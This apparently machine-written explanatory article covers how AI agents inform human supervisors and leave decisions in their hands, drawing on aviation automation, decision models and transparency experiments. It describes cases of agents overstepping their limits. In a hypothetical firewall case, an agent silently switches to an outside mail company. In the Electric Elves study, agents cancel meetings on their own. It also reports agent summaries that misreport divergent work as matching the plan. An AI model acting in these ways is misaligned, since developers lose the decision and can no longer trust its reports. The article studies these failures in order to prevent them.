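# How AI agents can keep human teammates informed while leaving decisions in human hands

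## What it means to be informed and to keep the decision

An AI agent is a software system or robot that takes actions to complete a task, rather than only answering questions. After an agent has worked on a task for an hour, it usually has more information about the state of the work than the person who assigned it, but that person is still responsible for the result. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, faced the same problem when airlines and chemical plants widely adopted automatic control. They asked what information a machine should give the people in charge of it, when, and in what form, so that those people understand the situation and decide the outcome themselves. Much of the vocabulary people now use for AI agents comes from that research on cockpits and control rooms.

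### A plan that fails halfway

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor offer a "plan mode". The agent reads the code and writes out which files it would change and how, and the developer reviews this plan before the agent edits anything. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about such plans. One described a plan that could never have worked because it relied on a connection that a network restriction ruled out. The restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki.

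Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to send customers' receipts through the company's central mail service, and approves its eight-step plan. At step five, the agent discovers that the company's firewall, which controls connections between its computers, blocks the shop's servers from reaching the mail service. There are three ways around this. The agent could use an outside mail company, which would work within the hour but would give customers' addresses to a third party. It could write the receipts to a shared folder that the mail service empties once an hour, so customers would get them late. Or the developer could ask the network team to change the firewall, which takes about a week.

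The agent might pick the outside company, finish the remaining steps and not mention the change. When the receipts arrive, the developer believes that the agent carried out the approved plan and does not know that there was a decision to make about customers' addresses. Users seem to recognise this danger. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from what people expect. The failures that participants rated as most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

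The agent might make the same choice and report it at the end. The developer can then object, but by that point later steps depend on the outside company, and the first addresses may already have gone out. The developer also has to find the change in the agent's summary, which may not mention it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much such summaries contain. Across 5,851 real coding sessions, the agent's report on its own work referred to about one action in eleven. That figure is not alarming by itself, since many actions are as trivial as opening a file. The reports also did not in general resemble the original plan more than the work actually done. More worryingly for sessions like this one, they tended more towards the plan the further the work diverged from it.

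Alternatively, the agent could stop, recommend the outside company with its reasons, and wait for approval. The developer then learns about the firewall before any address leaves the company, and makes the choice. But a developer who reads only the recommendation may never consider using the shared folder.

Or the agent could stop and ask, explaining the restriction, the three options and the drawbacks of each. This leaves the most for the developer to decide, but it also demands the most of their attention. They have to stop other work and think about mail routing for ten minutes, and if the question arrives at night, the task waits until morning. An agent that asked every time this kind of choice came up would cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they have to approve too many actions.

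### Billings's chain from command to information

The best-known argument for telling the developer about the firewall, even if the receipts arrive, comes from aviation. Billings wrote *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) for NASA in response to a complaint from the American airlines' trade association that the industry lacked a scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between pilot and machine. Accident rates at the time were steady or falling, but several accidents, and a larger number of lesser incidents, seemed to come from how crews and automation worked together.

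Billings started from the premise that the pilot in command is responsible for the safety of the flight and so must have the authority to determine what happens. The pilot also needs that authority because automation fails, often in ways nobody predicted, and someone has to notice the failure, correct its effects and carry on. This premise led him to a chain of requirements that some design standards later adopted.

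The human must be involved to be in command. This means having an active role, whether flying the aircraft directly or managing the people or machines that fly it. The role must also serve a real purpose. Billings warned that pilots would resent, and find ways around, any task that existed only to check that they were still in the cockpit.

To be involved, the human must be informed. Without information about how the operation is going, he wrote, a commander's decisions "approach randomness".

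Each condition in Billings's chain is necessary for the next but does not guarantee it, so informing people is not enough to put them in command. A developer who receives every log file from the agent may still play no part in the work, and one who comments on every step may still find that the agent ignores the comments.

Billings also required that the pilot be able to monitor the automation. Its behaviour must therefore be predictable, because a pilot notices a fault by comparing what the system does with a mental picture of what it normally does. Since people make mistakes as well, the automation should also monitor the pilot. Each party must also know what the other intends. In ordinary flight, pilots communicate their intent by filing a flight plan, and controllers answer with a clearance, but this routine breaks down in emergencies. In one study he cited, handling an in-flight emergency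 led to a further problem in about a third of cases, often for other aircraft. He thought that better communication of intent would have prevented some of these problems, but conceded that the incident reports could not prove it.

An approved plan does the same job for a coding agent as a flight plan does for an aircraft. If the agent departs from the plan without telling the developer, the developer will keep checking its work against a plan it has abandoned. Predictability is harder to achieve with these agents than with the automation Billings knew, which followed rules that engineers had fixed in advance. An agent built on a language model may solve the same problem differently on two occasions. A developer can still reasonably hope to predict where the agent will stop and ask, for instance before sending customers' data outside the company. The agreed limits on what an agent may do,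 spend and change make up its scope of autonomy.

The principles are informed argument. Billings based them on 35 years of work with pilots, controllers and manufacturers and on accident and incident reports, not on experiments comparing different sets of principles. He called many elements of the document arguable.

### Situation awareness and shared mental models

Human factors researchers have a more precise term for being informed, "situation awareness". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the engineer Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. In the receipts case, a developer who sees "connection refused" in the agent's output has reached the first level. A developer who realises that the firewall blocks the mail service, and that steps six to eight therefore cannot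 work as written, has reached the second. At the third level, the developer foresees that using the outside company will require a privacy review, which will delay Friday's launch. An agent can provide everything needed for the first level and nothing for the other two, as a raw activity log roughly does.

The right person also has to have this awareness. The National Academies adopt Endsley's view that a team has situation awareness only to the degree that every member has the awareness his or her own responsibilities require. By this standard the shop's team fails in the silent version of the case, even though the agent has all the facts. The concept has some empirical support. Endsley found 47 studies, in fields including military aviation and command, in which situation awareness predicted performance. Researchers have since built a model of agent transparency on the same three levels.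 Transparency here means how far an agent shows its current actions, reasons, predictions and uncertainty.

Situation awareness changes from minute to minute. It draws on knowledge that changes more slowly, about how things work and who does what, and teams do better when their members share that knowledge. The psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse described such shared mental models in 1993. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as covering both the task (its goals, procedures, equipment and constraints) and the team (its roles, norms and skills). They are valuable because they help teammates anticipate one another's needs and actions. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) point to medical and military teams, whose members have to do this because the work leaves little time to ask.

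Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, divides what an AI system might convey into four parts, with an example of each. The system could state its current objective (the task), warn that it is over-sensitive to noise in this kind of data (the equipment), note that a decision needs ethical judgement, which is the human's domain (the team), or mark an alert as needing the person's immediate attention (their interaction). The part about the team would have mattered most at step five. If the developer and the agent both assume that people decide where customer data goes, the agent has a reason to stop at that step but not over the name of a variable.

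Sharing a document does not guarantee a shared model of the work. Lindley and colleagues followed a small scientific team that kept its notes and specifications in one repository for both people and agents. When the team's agent asked three members the same question, each gave a different answer. Written plans also go out of date when circumstances change, as the eight-step plan does once the agent has hit the firewall. The researchers present their three case studies as illustrations, not as a test. When they say an agent "understands" something, they refer only to the representations it maintains and the actions it produces.

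### Who does the work and who settles the outcome

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that a machine can take over work at four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and acting. The degree of automation is how much of this work the machine does across all four stages. In every version of the receipts case, the agent gathers and interprets the information. If it asks, it leaves the choice to the developer. If it recommends an option, it also does part of the choosing, and if it goes ahead, it does everything. Acting silently and acting with a report have the same degree of automation and differ only in what the developer learns. A designer can therefore reduce some of the harm of silent action by having the agent report what it did, without taking any work away from it.

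The division also shows how a person can lose a decision before making the choice. If the agent misreads the refused connection as a temporary fault in the mail service, the developer will choose freely among options that do not fit the problem.

Billings distinguished two ways of supervising a machine that can do the whole job. Under management by consent, the machine waits for approval before each new phase. The Airbus A320, for example, would not begin a programmed descent until the pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the machine proceeds unless the person objects. Billings leaned towards management by consent because it keeps pilots aware of what the system is about to do, but he insisted that the consent be informed.

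That condition separates two things that people usually treat as one when they talk about "keeping a human in the loop". Decision authority is the recognised right to make a choice and have it stand. Effective control is the degree to which a person's own judgement actually determines the outcome. A rough test of effective control is whether the outcome would have been different had the person judged differently, and whether the person knew enough to judge at all.

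People can keep full authority over an agent's decisions while losing control of them in practice. Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing straight through the review. Five had accepted plans that they did not fully understand. One reported that an agent's repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". All of these people could have refused. Not all of this was negligence. Some accepted a plan because they could undo the work later, and one spent under five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line, which postponed control rather than giving it up. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the counts are weak evidence about developers in general.

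Control can also pass to whoever designed the system. The A320's flight computers stop the pilot from exceeding set limits on bank angle and other aspects of flight, while the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 lets the pilot override its automatic protection by applying more force to the controls. Billings observed that hard limits give designers ultimate command, although the pilot still bears the responsibility.

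Interruptibility means that a person can stop or redirect an agent at any point without causing damage. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, notes that operators can simply shut down some processes but must stabilise others, such as an aircraft in the air. Similarly, if a developer stops a coding agent after it has removed the shop's old mail code but before it has finished the new code, customers will get no receipts. The developer can stop the agent safely if it works on a separate copy until everything runs.

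A notification, by contrast, is a message by which the agent claims a person's attention. Good interruptibility is of little use to someone who does not know that there is a reason to interrupt, and a prompt notification is of little use to someone who can no longer change anything. At present many developers cover the gap by watching. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said that they *From Delegation to Action Approval*

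In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Billings wanted pilots to have better than that. He wrote that automation should never fail silently, and gave the example of the autopilot, which usually signals its disconnection with both a light and a sound.

### Too little information, too much, and advice

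Having a person watch an automated system is a poor safeguard, and Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was the first to explain clearly why. Engineers automate a process because the machine controls it better than the operator does, and then they ask the operator to check that the machine is working. Studies of vigilance had already found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Bainbridge also concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" if the computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, because the person cannot then verify its decisions as they happen.

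A person monitoring an automated system also cannot easily take over. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to an automated plant by an alarm has to act without that preparation, and so does a developer who returns from other work to a question about step five. Bainbridge based this argument on existing studies of process plants and cockpits, decades before language models. But *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three domains, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

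An agent can tell people too little or too much. Too little information leaves a person unable to decide, as in the silent version of the receipts case. A complete record would make the firewall hard to notice among hundreds of routine actions, and Billings judged too much information at least as dangerous as too little. Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

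So the agent has to select what to report, and that already involves some interpretation. The shortest useful message is often a recommendation, which invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Billings saw this happen with altitude alerts in cockpits. Designers had added the alerts as a backup for pilots who missed a step, but once they had proved dependable for a while, crews came to treat them as the main safeguard. He wrote that designers should assume that pilots will rely on reliable automation, "because they will". He expected more trouble from systems that advise on decisions, since a poor decision may be much harder to detect than a faulty component. Explaining the advice does not necessarily help. Felder and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations,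 whether or not the recommendations were correct.

A person in this position can have full authority to approve a decision that the agent has in effect already made. Some designs do better than others. When Felder and colleagues gave 16 developers a structured plan in which they could challenge individual assumptions, the developers reported greater control than with the agents' ordinary plan modes, but they also spent longer on the review. It is unclear whether people would keep up that effort over months of routine approvals. Billings favoured consent to keep pilots involved, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to stop it from becoming perfunctory.

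## Decision models of when an agent should act, ask or report

If people pay less attention the more often an agent asks, decision theory offers a way to choose which questions are worth asking. The designer estimates how likely the agent is to be wrong and how much harm or inconvenience each action would cause, and has the agent take the action that would cause the least on average. Horvitz worked this out for a calendar assistant in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999).

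### Expected costs in a calendar assistant

Eric Horvitz's program LookOut ran on top of Microsoft's Outlook e-mail and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate how likely the user was to want an appointment. Horvitz had initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. After making the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in.

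Take the choice between acting and doing nothing first. Call the harm of opening an unwanted calendar h, and the benefit of opening a wanted one b. If the probability that the user wants an appointment is p, acting gains p × b on average and loses (1 − p) × h. It is worth doing when p is above the threshold

p* = h / (h + b)

If opening an unwanted calendar does three times as much harm as opening a wanted one does good, LookOut should open the calendar only when the probability that the user wants it is above 75%. This threshold is higher when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted window does more harm then, and lower when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if help fails to appear.

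A question usually bothers an uninterested user less than an unwanted calendar window would, but it is slower than opening the calendar for a user who wants it. LookOut therefore had two thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two and acted above the upper one. Users could set the thresholds directly or set the values LookOut used to calculate them.

Horvitz also tried to make LookOut's mistakes less harmful. If LookOut could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. It also waited before offering help, because data from several users showed that people spent longer on long messages before turning to the calendar. The paper describes a working prototype and the reasoning behind it, but includes no controlled comparison of whether people with LookOut scheduled meetings better or felt less bothered.

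### A worked example with reports

An agent with a delegated task usually cannot do nothing, because someone is expecting the work. It can act silently, act and report, or ask first. Suppose the online shop's coding agent has to choose between two layouts for the receipts and has a 20% chance of picking the wrong one. The following figures, in minutes of lost work, are invented. A wrong layout wastes 60 minutes if the developer finds it late, when other work depends on it, and 10 if the developer finds it early. Reading a report takes 1 minute. Asking a question uses up 5 minutes for the interruption, plus 1 for each minute the agent waits.

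The expected loss from acting silently is then 20% of 60, or 12. If the agent acts and reports, the expected loss is 1 for reading the report plus 20% of 10, or 3 in total. If it asks, the loss is 5 plus the wait, so acting and reporting is better even if the developer would answer at once.

Now suppose the agent is about to e-mail the new receipts to yesterday's customers. Nobody can recall the e-mails, so a mistake wastes 60 minutes no matter when the developer learns of it. Reporting therefore saves nothing and adds a minute of reading to the expected loss of 12 minutes. Asking is better than acting silently if the answer comes within 7 minutes.

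| | Reversible, 20% chance of error | Irreversible, 20% chance of error | Irreversible, 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act silently | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Act and report | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| Ask first | 5 + wait | 5 + wait | 5 + wait |

With these figures, reporting is the best choice for reversible actions over a wide range of error probabilities. Staying silent is better only when the chance of error is below 2%, and asking is better only when it is above 40% and the developer replies immediately.

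The example assumes that the developer reads the report and spots the mistake. If the developer spots it only sometimes, the advantage of reporting shrinks quickly. At a 20% chance of error, asking a question that gets an immediate answer becomes better than reporting once the developer would miss more than one mistake in five. A report that leaves out the choice of layout takes a minute to read and prevents nothing. This matters because coding agents mention few of their actions in their summaries.

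### Authority as a cost or as a constraint

When the chance of error is 5%, acting silently has an expected loss of 3, even if nobody can undo the result. Asking has an expected loss of at least 5, so the agent never asks, however quickly the developer would reply. The developer would probably want this for the layout of a receipt.

But suppose the irreversible step is the one from the firewall case, passing customers' addresses to an outside mail company. The agent might well be 95% sure the developer would agree, but the choice still belongs to the developer or someone else at the company. Predicting their decision correctly is different from letting them make it. If the developer had learned something that morning that changed their view, the agent would not know and would send the addresses anyway.

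A designer can't fix this by raising the penalty for a mistake, because with any finite penalty the agent will decide alone once it is confident enough. If the penalty is 600 instead of 60, the expected loss from acting is 30, and the agent will wait up to 25 minutes for an answer. But if it becomes 99.5% sure, the expected loss falls back to 3 and it stops asking.

Alternatively, the designer could penalize the agent for taking a decision that belongs to someone else, whether or not it guesses right. With a penalty of 20 on top of the original 3, the agent asks only when it expects an answer within 18 minutes. It would then respect the developer's authority when the developer is at their desk, but override it when they are away at lunch.

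When a decision model treats human authority as a constraint, the agent cannot make a decision reserved for a person. It asks, and if nobody answers, it waits or does something that leaves the choice open.

The main argument for treating authority as a penalty rather than a constraint is that a constraint applies however little is at stake. Work can stop overnight over a question with an obvious answer. Someone also has to list the reserved decisions in advance, and a cautious person will list too many, which leads to approval fatigue. Waiting can do harm too. If a faulty program were e-mailing every customer once a minute, few developers would want the agent to ask before stopping it.

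The strongest reason for a constraint is that the expected-loss calculation relies on the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. An agent that is wrong 20% of the time but estimates 5% will act silently, expecting a loss of 3 when the true expected loss is 12. Overconfident agents would escape supervision when they most need it. A constraint applies whatever the agent estimates. It is also easier to predict, as Billings wanted of any machine that people have to monitor. Written rules that require an agent to pause before certain actions are constraints of this kind.

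These arguments support setting a few constraints for decisions that someone has deliberately reserved and using expected utility for all others. Horvitz's thresholds already allowed something similar, since a user could make asking compulsory by setting the upper threshold at certainty. Neither approach specifies what the agent should do when it asks and nobody replies.

### The Electric Elves

A research group at the University of Southern California met that problem in its own office in 2000. The group had built Electric Elves, a team of software agents that helped its members with everyday organisation. Each person had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch, volunteer its user for presentations and post the user's location on a web page. Friday contacted its user through a dialog box on the computer, a mobile phone or a Palm handheld. *Towards Adjustable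 Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the group's experience with the system.

The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices. It used one set of learned rules to decide what to do and another to decide whether to act alone or ask the user. Early tests were promising, but once Friday had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room, not knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers therefore had Friday make the decision itself if the user did not answer within five minutes.

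This caused worse problems. One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third correctly followed a rule it had learned and postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

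Scerri and colleagues concluded that Friday should plan a sequence of steps, which they called a transfer-of-control strategy, rather than a single handover. They wrote H(5)A for "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". A third kind of step, D, changes the arrangements with other people to allow more time for a decision, for example by postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. In the strategy HDHA, the agent asks, postpones the meeting, asks again and decides for itself only if there is still no answer.

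The model scored each strategy by the quality of each party's decision, minus a penalty for making everyone wait for it. It averaged this score over the times at which an answer might arrive, and also subtracted a penalty for any postponement. The chance of an answer depended heavily on where the user was. Users took about five minutes on average to reply at the office computer and about an hour on the handheld.

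In this model, the agent should take a decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the amount by which the person's decision would be better than its own. If that loss does not accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, the agent should keep waiting. Postponing helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely, since otherwise the extra time makes little difference. No strategy is best in every situation. For a user in the office who had an active part in a small meeting, deciding alone scored 14.8, asking and waiting without limit scored −277, and asking and then eventually deciding alone scored 41.9.

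The new Friday calculated the best action for each of about 2,800 possible situations per meeting, and could not reschedule the same meeting more than three times. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes themselves. None of the four failures recurred. Friday's remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary.

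This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one team of researchers using a system they had built, with no comparison group. The users also changed their behavior to suit the agents. Although they kept the authority to overrule Friday, some began arriving a minute or two early so that it would not decide they were late and postpone the meeting.

Most of the best strategies ended with the agent deciding. If a user's phone is in another room, the agent treats their silence as permission, as in management by exception. When the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday asked more often at first and then less. At the highest penalties it acted alone, despite its poor judgement, because a reply might come too late. An agent that weighs authority only as a penalty will therefore take decisions away from people when time is shortest, which may also be when they most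 want a say.

Users of the Elves asked for some protection against this, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or situations. Some people barred their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required Friday to ask in certain circumstances, whatever the calculation favoured. The planning method found the best strategy that broke none of these rules. Ten rules pooled from all the users eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 situations, but no single user was willing or able to supply ten. The rules could reserve important decisions for users, but the agent still needed the cost model for the rest.

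The D step also partly addresses the complaint that constraints stop work. A coding agent that must not choose a mail company can still queue the receipts until morning, which makes customers wait but keeps the developer's choice open.

### Several agents and one person's attention

LookOut and Friday each dealt with one user's decisions in isolation. People now often run several coding agents at once, and answering one agent's question delays the answer to another's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this situation.

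Each agent in their model has a task with one missing piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search old records for the answer or do work that does not depend on it. It can also ask the manager, who is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period. While a question is waiting, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. Delays, searches, notifications and answers all carry a penalty. A central controller decides which agent asks and which question the manager sees first.

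The model also assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that agents never act on a guess. They therefore only decide whether to ask a person or search further, and do not face the choice Horvitz studied between asking and acting.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with plenty of other work should sometimes ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while the agent is busy. In one of their cases, an agent with nothing else to do should search the records first, and the manager answers half the time. If the same agent has one more unit of work, it should ask immediately, and the manager answers 75% of the time. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase how often the manager answers, even as it lowers the total cost. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers should not judge an agent only by how rarely it asks.

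The order in which a manager should answer agents' questions depends on the whole set of questions. Suppose that task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer is probably not. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should deal with A first. If there is also a task C whose answer only the manager has, B should go first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the manager free for C. A fixed priority score for each task cannot produce this reversal.

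Exact solutions become impractical as the number of tasks grows, so the researchers devised an approximation that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible. It cost 18% to 31% less on average than three simple rules, such as always asking, or searching once before asking. In these small cases, it cost only 1.1% less than a policy that ignored the other agents' needs, but the difference reached 12.1% in larger simulations with 48 tasks.

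They then had a language model carry out simulated purchasing tasks, four at a time, with a scripted manager. When searching was expensive and the manager was available a quarter of the time, the method cost 11.2% less on average than the policy that ignored other agents. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, but the average was close to the 9.4% that the decision model predicted. When searching was expensive but the manager was always available, the two policies cost exactly the same.

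This kind of coordination may therefore not be worth building for someone who runs two agents and stays at the keyboard. It matters more for a person who supervises dozens of agents between meetings. The scripted manager never misread a question, and the model treated the fortieth answer as no more burdensome than the first. If people tire of approving requests, the model understates the burden of frequent questions. The researchers acknowledge that it also doesn't capture how people check in for a while and answer several questions together.

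### Choosing the moment to interrupt

An agent with something worth saying still has to choose when to say it. The most direct comparison of the options is McFarlane's *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (2002). Its 36 participants played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. From time to time they also had to match coloured shapes, and this task covered the game while it continued.

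McFarlane tested four ways of presenting the matching tasks. In the immediate condition, the tasks appeared immediately. In the negotiated condition, a brief flash announced each task, and the player chose when to open it. In the mediated condition, the computer held tasks back while many diplomats were in the air. In the scheduled condition, the computer released them every 25 seconds.

Players caught the most diplomats when they could negotiate, but they also put off the interruptions and left more of them undone than in the immediate condition. They finished the matching tasks soonest in the immediate condition, but made more mistakes in them. McFarlane recommended negotiation in general, and immediate interruption where small delays matter.

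This suits the receipts case reasonably well. The agent can use a small signal to show that it has a question about the firewall and wait until the developer finishes a thought, but it should interrupt immediately to warn that it is e-mailing the wrong customers. However, players in the negotiated condition could also leave a queue of matching tasks halfway through and return to the game, which the other conditions did not allow, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from timing. The interruptions also had nothing to do with the game, whereas an agent's message may be disruptive and still contain exactly what the person needs.

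Players also differed in which method they preferred. Seventeen preferred negotiation, seven mediation, six immediate interruption and five the schedule. They tended to play the game best under the method they liked best, which is a reason to let users choose.

In a more recent experiment, *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Xia and colleagues gave 18 participants three versions of a programming assistant built on a language model. The first responded only to requests. The second also offered help unprompted, at moments when its designers expected people to be between tasks. People understood its responses faster than the first version's, but it disrupted their work and left them less aware of what it was doing. The third added a visible cursor showing where the assistant was working and let people hold conversations attached to particular lines of code. It caused less disruption and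 improved awareness, but because both features were added together, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. Some participants also felt that they understood their own code less well, which measuring speed alone could miss.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed developers at work for five days. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that arrived just after they had committed a change, which is a natural pause in programming. After turning down one of the AI's edits, they dismissed 62% of the suggestions that followed. They also interpreted unrequested suggestions faster than help they had asked for, but the comparison is limited because the unrequested suggestions were mostly ready-made changes, while the requested help more often consisted of example code. The findings about pauses and recent refusals are more useful to a designer because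 an agent can detect both without estimating what the person is thinking.

People's sense of control is a poor guide to whether an agent intervenes at the right times. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compared two ways of triggering AI help during problem solving. People whose help was triggered by a timer had less direct control over when it arrived, but they performed about as well as the other group and did not report a loss of agency. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) cites studies in which controls that had no effect on a system's behaviour still made people feel more in control. A developer may therefore be content with an agent's notifications even while the agent makes the important decisions.

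## Laboratory experiments on what an agent discloses

In the mid-2010s, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida ran a series of experiments on what an agent should tell the people it works with. They put people in charge of simulated robots, had a software agent recommend what to do next, and varied how much of the agent's reasoning people saw. The agents followed scripts, so the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong and could count how often people accepted them, which is much harder to do with an unscripted agent doing real work.

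### Three levels of disclosure

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the model behind most of these experiments, known as SAT. It sorts what an agent can show into three levels, which roughly match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely its plan is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are.

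When the firewall blocks the mail service at step five of the receipts plan, a coding agent's message might contain the following. The times and numbers are invented.

| Level | Content of the message |
|---|---|
| 1. Actions and plans | Step 5 of 8 has stopped because the shop's servers cannot reach the mail service. Proposed next step: send receipts through an outside mail company. |
| 2. Reasons | The firewall blocks the connection. The outside company would work within the hour. A shared folder would delay receipts by up to an hour, and a firewall change would take about a week. |
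| 3. Predictions and uncertainty | Receipts should start going out by 3 p.m. The outside company would receive about 400 customers' addresses today. It is unclear whether the shop's privacy policy allows this. |

A developer who sees only level 1 can approve or refuse the plan but has little basis for choosing. Level 2 adds the shared folder, which the developer might not have thought of. Level 3 shows that approving the plan also means deciding what happens to customers' addresses.

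Endsley's levels build on each other, since a person must perceive a situation before understanding it. Chen and colleagues thought an agent's messages could skip a level, because an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasons.

The researchers wanted transparency to produce calibrated trust, which means that people accept an agent's recommendations when it is right and override them when it is wrong. They did not expect transparency to make people trust an agent more, because seeing more of how an unreliable agent works should lower people's trust in it. They called accepting a bad recommendation misuse and overriding a good one disuse.

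The number of bad recommendations that people reject is the better measure of effective control, because someone who approves everything will appear to have excellent judgment whenever the agent is right.

Level 3 is the hardest to present because people are bad at reading probabilities. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues suggested using ranges or graphics instead of single numbers. They cited an air traffic experiment in which showing the uncertainty in an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than showing the automated system's probability estimate, with or without the logic behind the estimate.

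### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had students direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first plan and a second one, and the student chose between them. The students completed three blocks of eight missions, one block at each level of transparency. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the agent's first plan wrong.

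In the first condition, the agent showed only the basic plan. In the second, it also explained its reasons with text and a wheel-shaped chart of factors such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. In the third, it added what it was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, gives the rates at which students chose correctly. The plan-only figures below are calculated from the increases it reports. The bottom row combines the two rates, weighted to reflect that the agent was right five times in eight.

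| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the first plan when it was right | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected the first plan when it was wrong | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Chose correctly overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |

A student who always took the first plan would have been right 62.5% of the time. When students saw only the plan, they beat that figure by less than six percentage points. When they also saw the agent's reasons and uncertainty, they beat it by more than 23 points, though they still accepted about one bad plan in five.

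The reasons helped about equally with good and bad plans. The uncertainty information made almost no difference to good plans but raised rejection of bad ones by 14 points. Bhaskara concludes that it encouraged people to question the agent. This fits the way the agent went wrong in this experiment, because the students had messages related to the plan, and a note about what the agent did not know could prompt them to consider whether those messages mattered.

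These gains came without longer decision times or higher reported workload. Students also trusted the agent's suggestions more when it gave all the information than when it gave only the plan, although their trust in its analysis of the facts did not change.

Mercado and colleagues' top condition combined predictions with uncertainty, so Stowers and colleagues tested them separately in a follow-up. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), Chen and colleagues' later revision of the SAT model, reports that people again performed best when they had all the information. Their workload did not rise, but this time they took longer to decide. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated an interface built on the model, found that usability seemed to fall when the agent displayed its uncertainty, even though performance improved.

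### The RoboLeader convoy

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues found that additional information could also make people less careful. Their participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated city. Icons on a map marked possible dangers on the planned route, and a commander sent messages saying whether each danger was real or had passed. Over three half-hour missions, an agent called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Participants also had to look for threats in the vehicles' camera feeds and answer the commander's questions.

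The first experiment had 60 participants in three groups of 20. One group received only the recommendation to change route. The second also received the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third received both of these and the age of the report RoboLeader had used, such as one hour. All participants had enough information to choose the right route without RoboLeader.

In the second experiment, with 60 new participants, the map showed dangers on both the original route and the alternative. RoboLeader's explanations were also longer, covering each danger and how much weight RoboLeader had given it.

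| Average per participant | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: bad recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Experiment 1: good recommendations rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 2: bad recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
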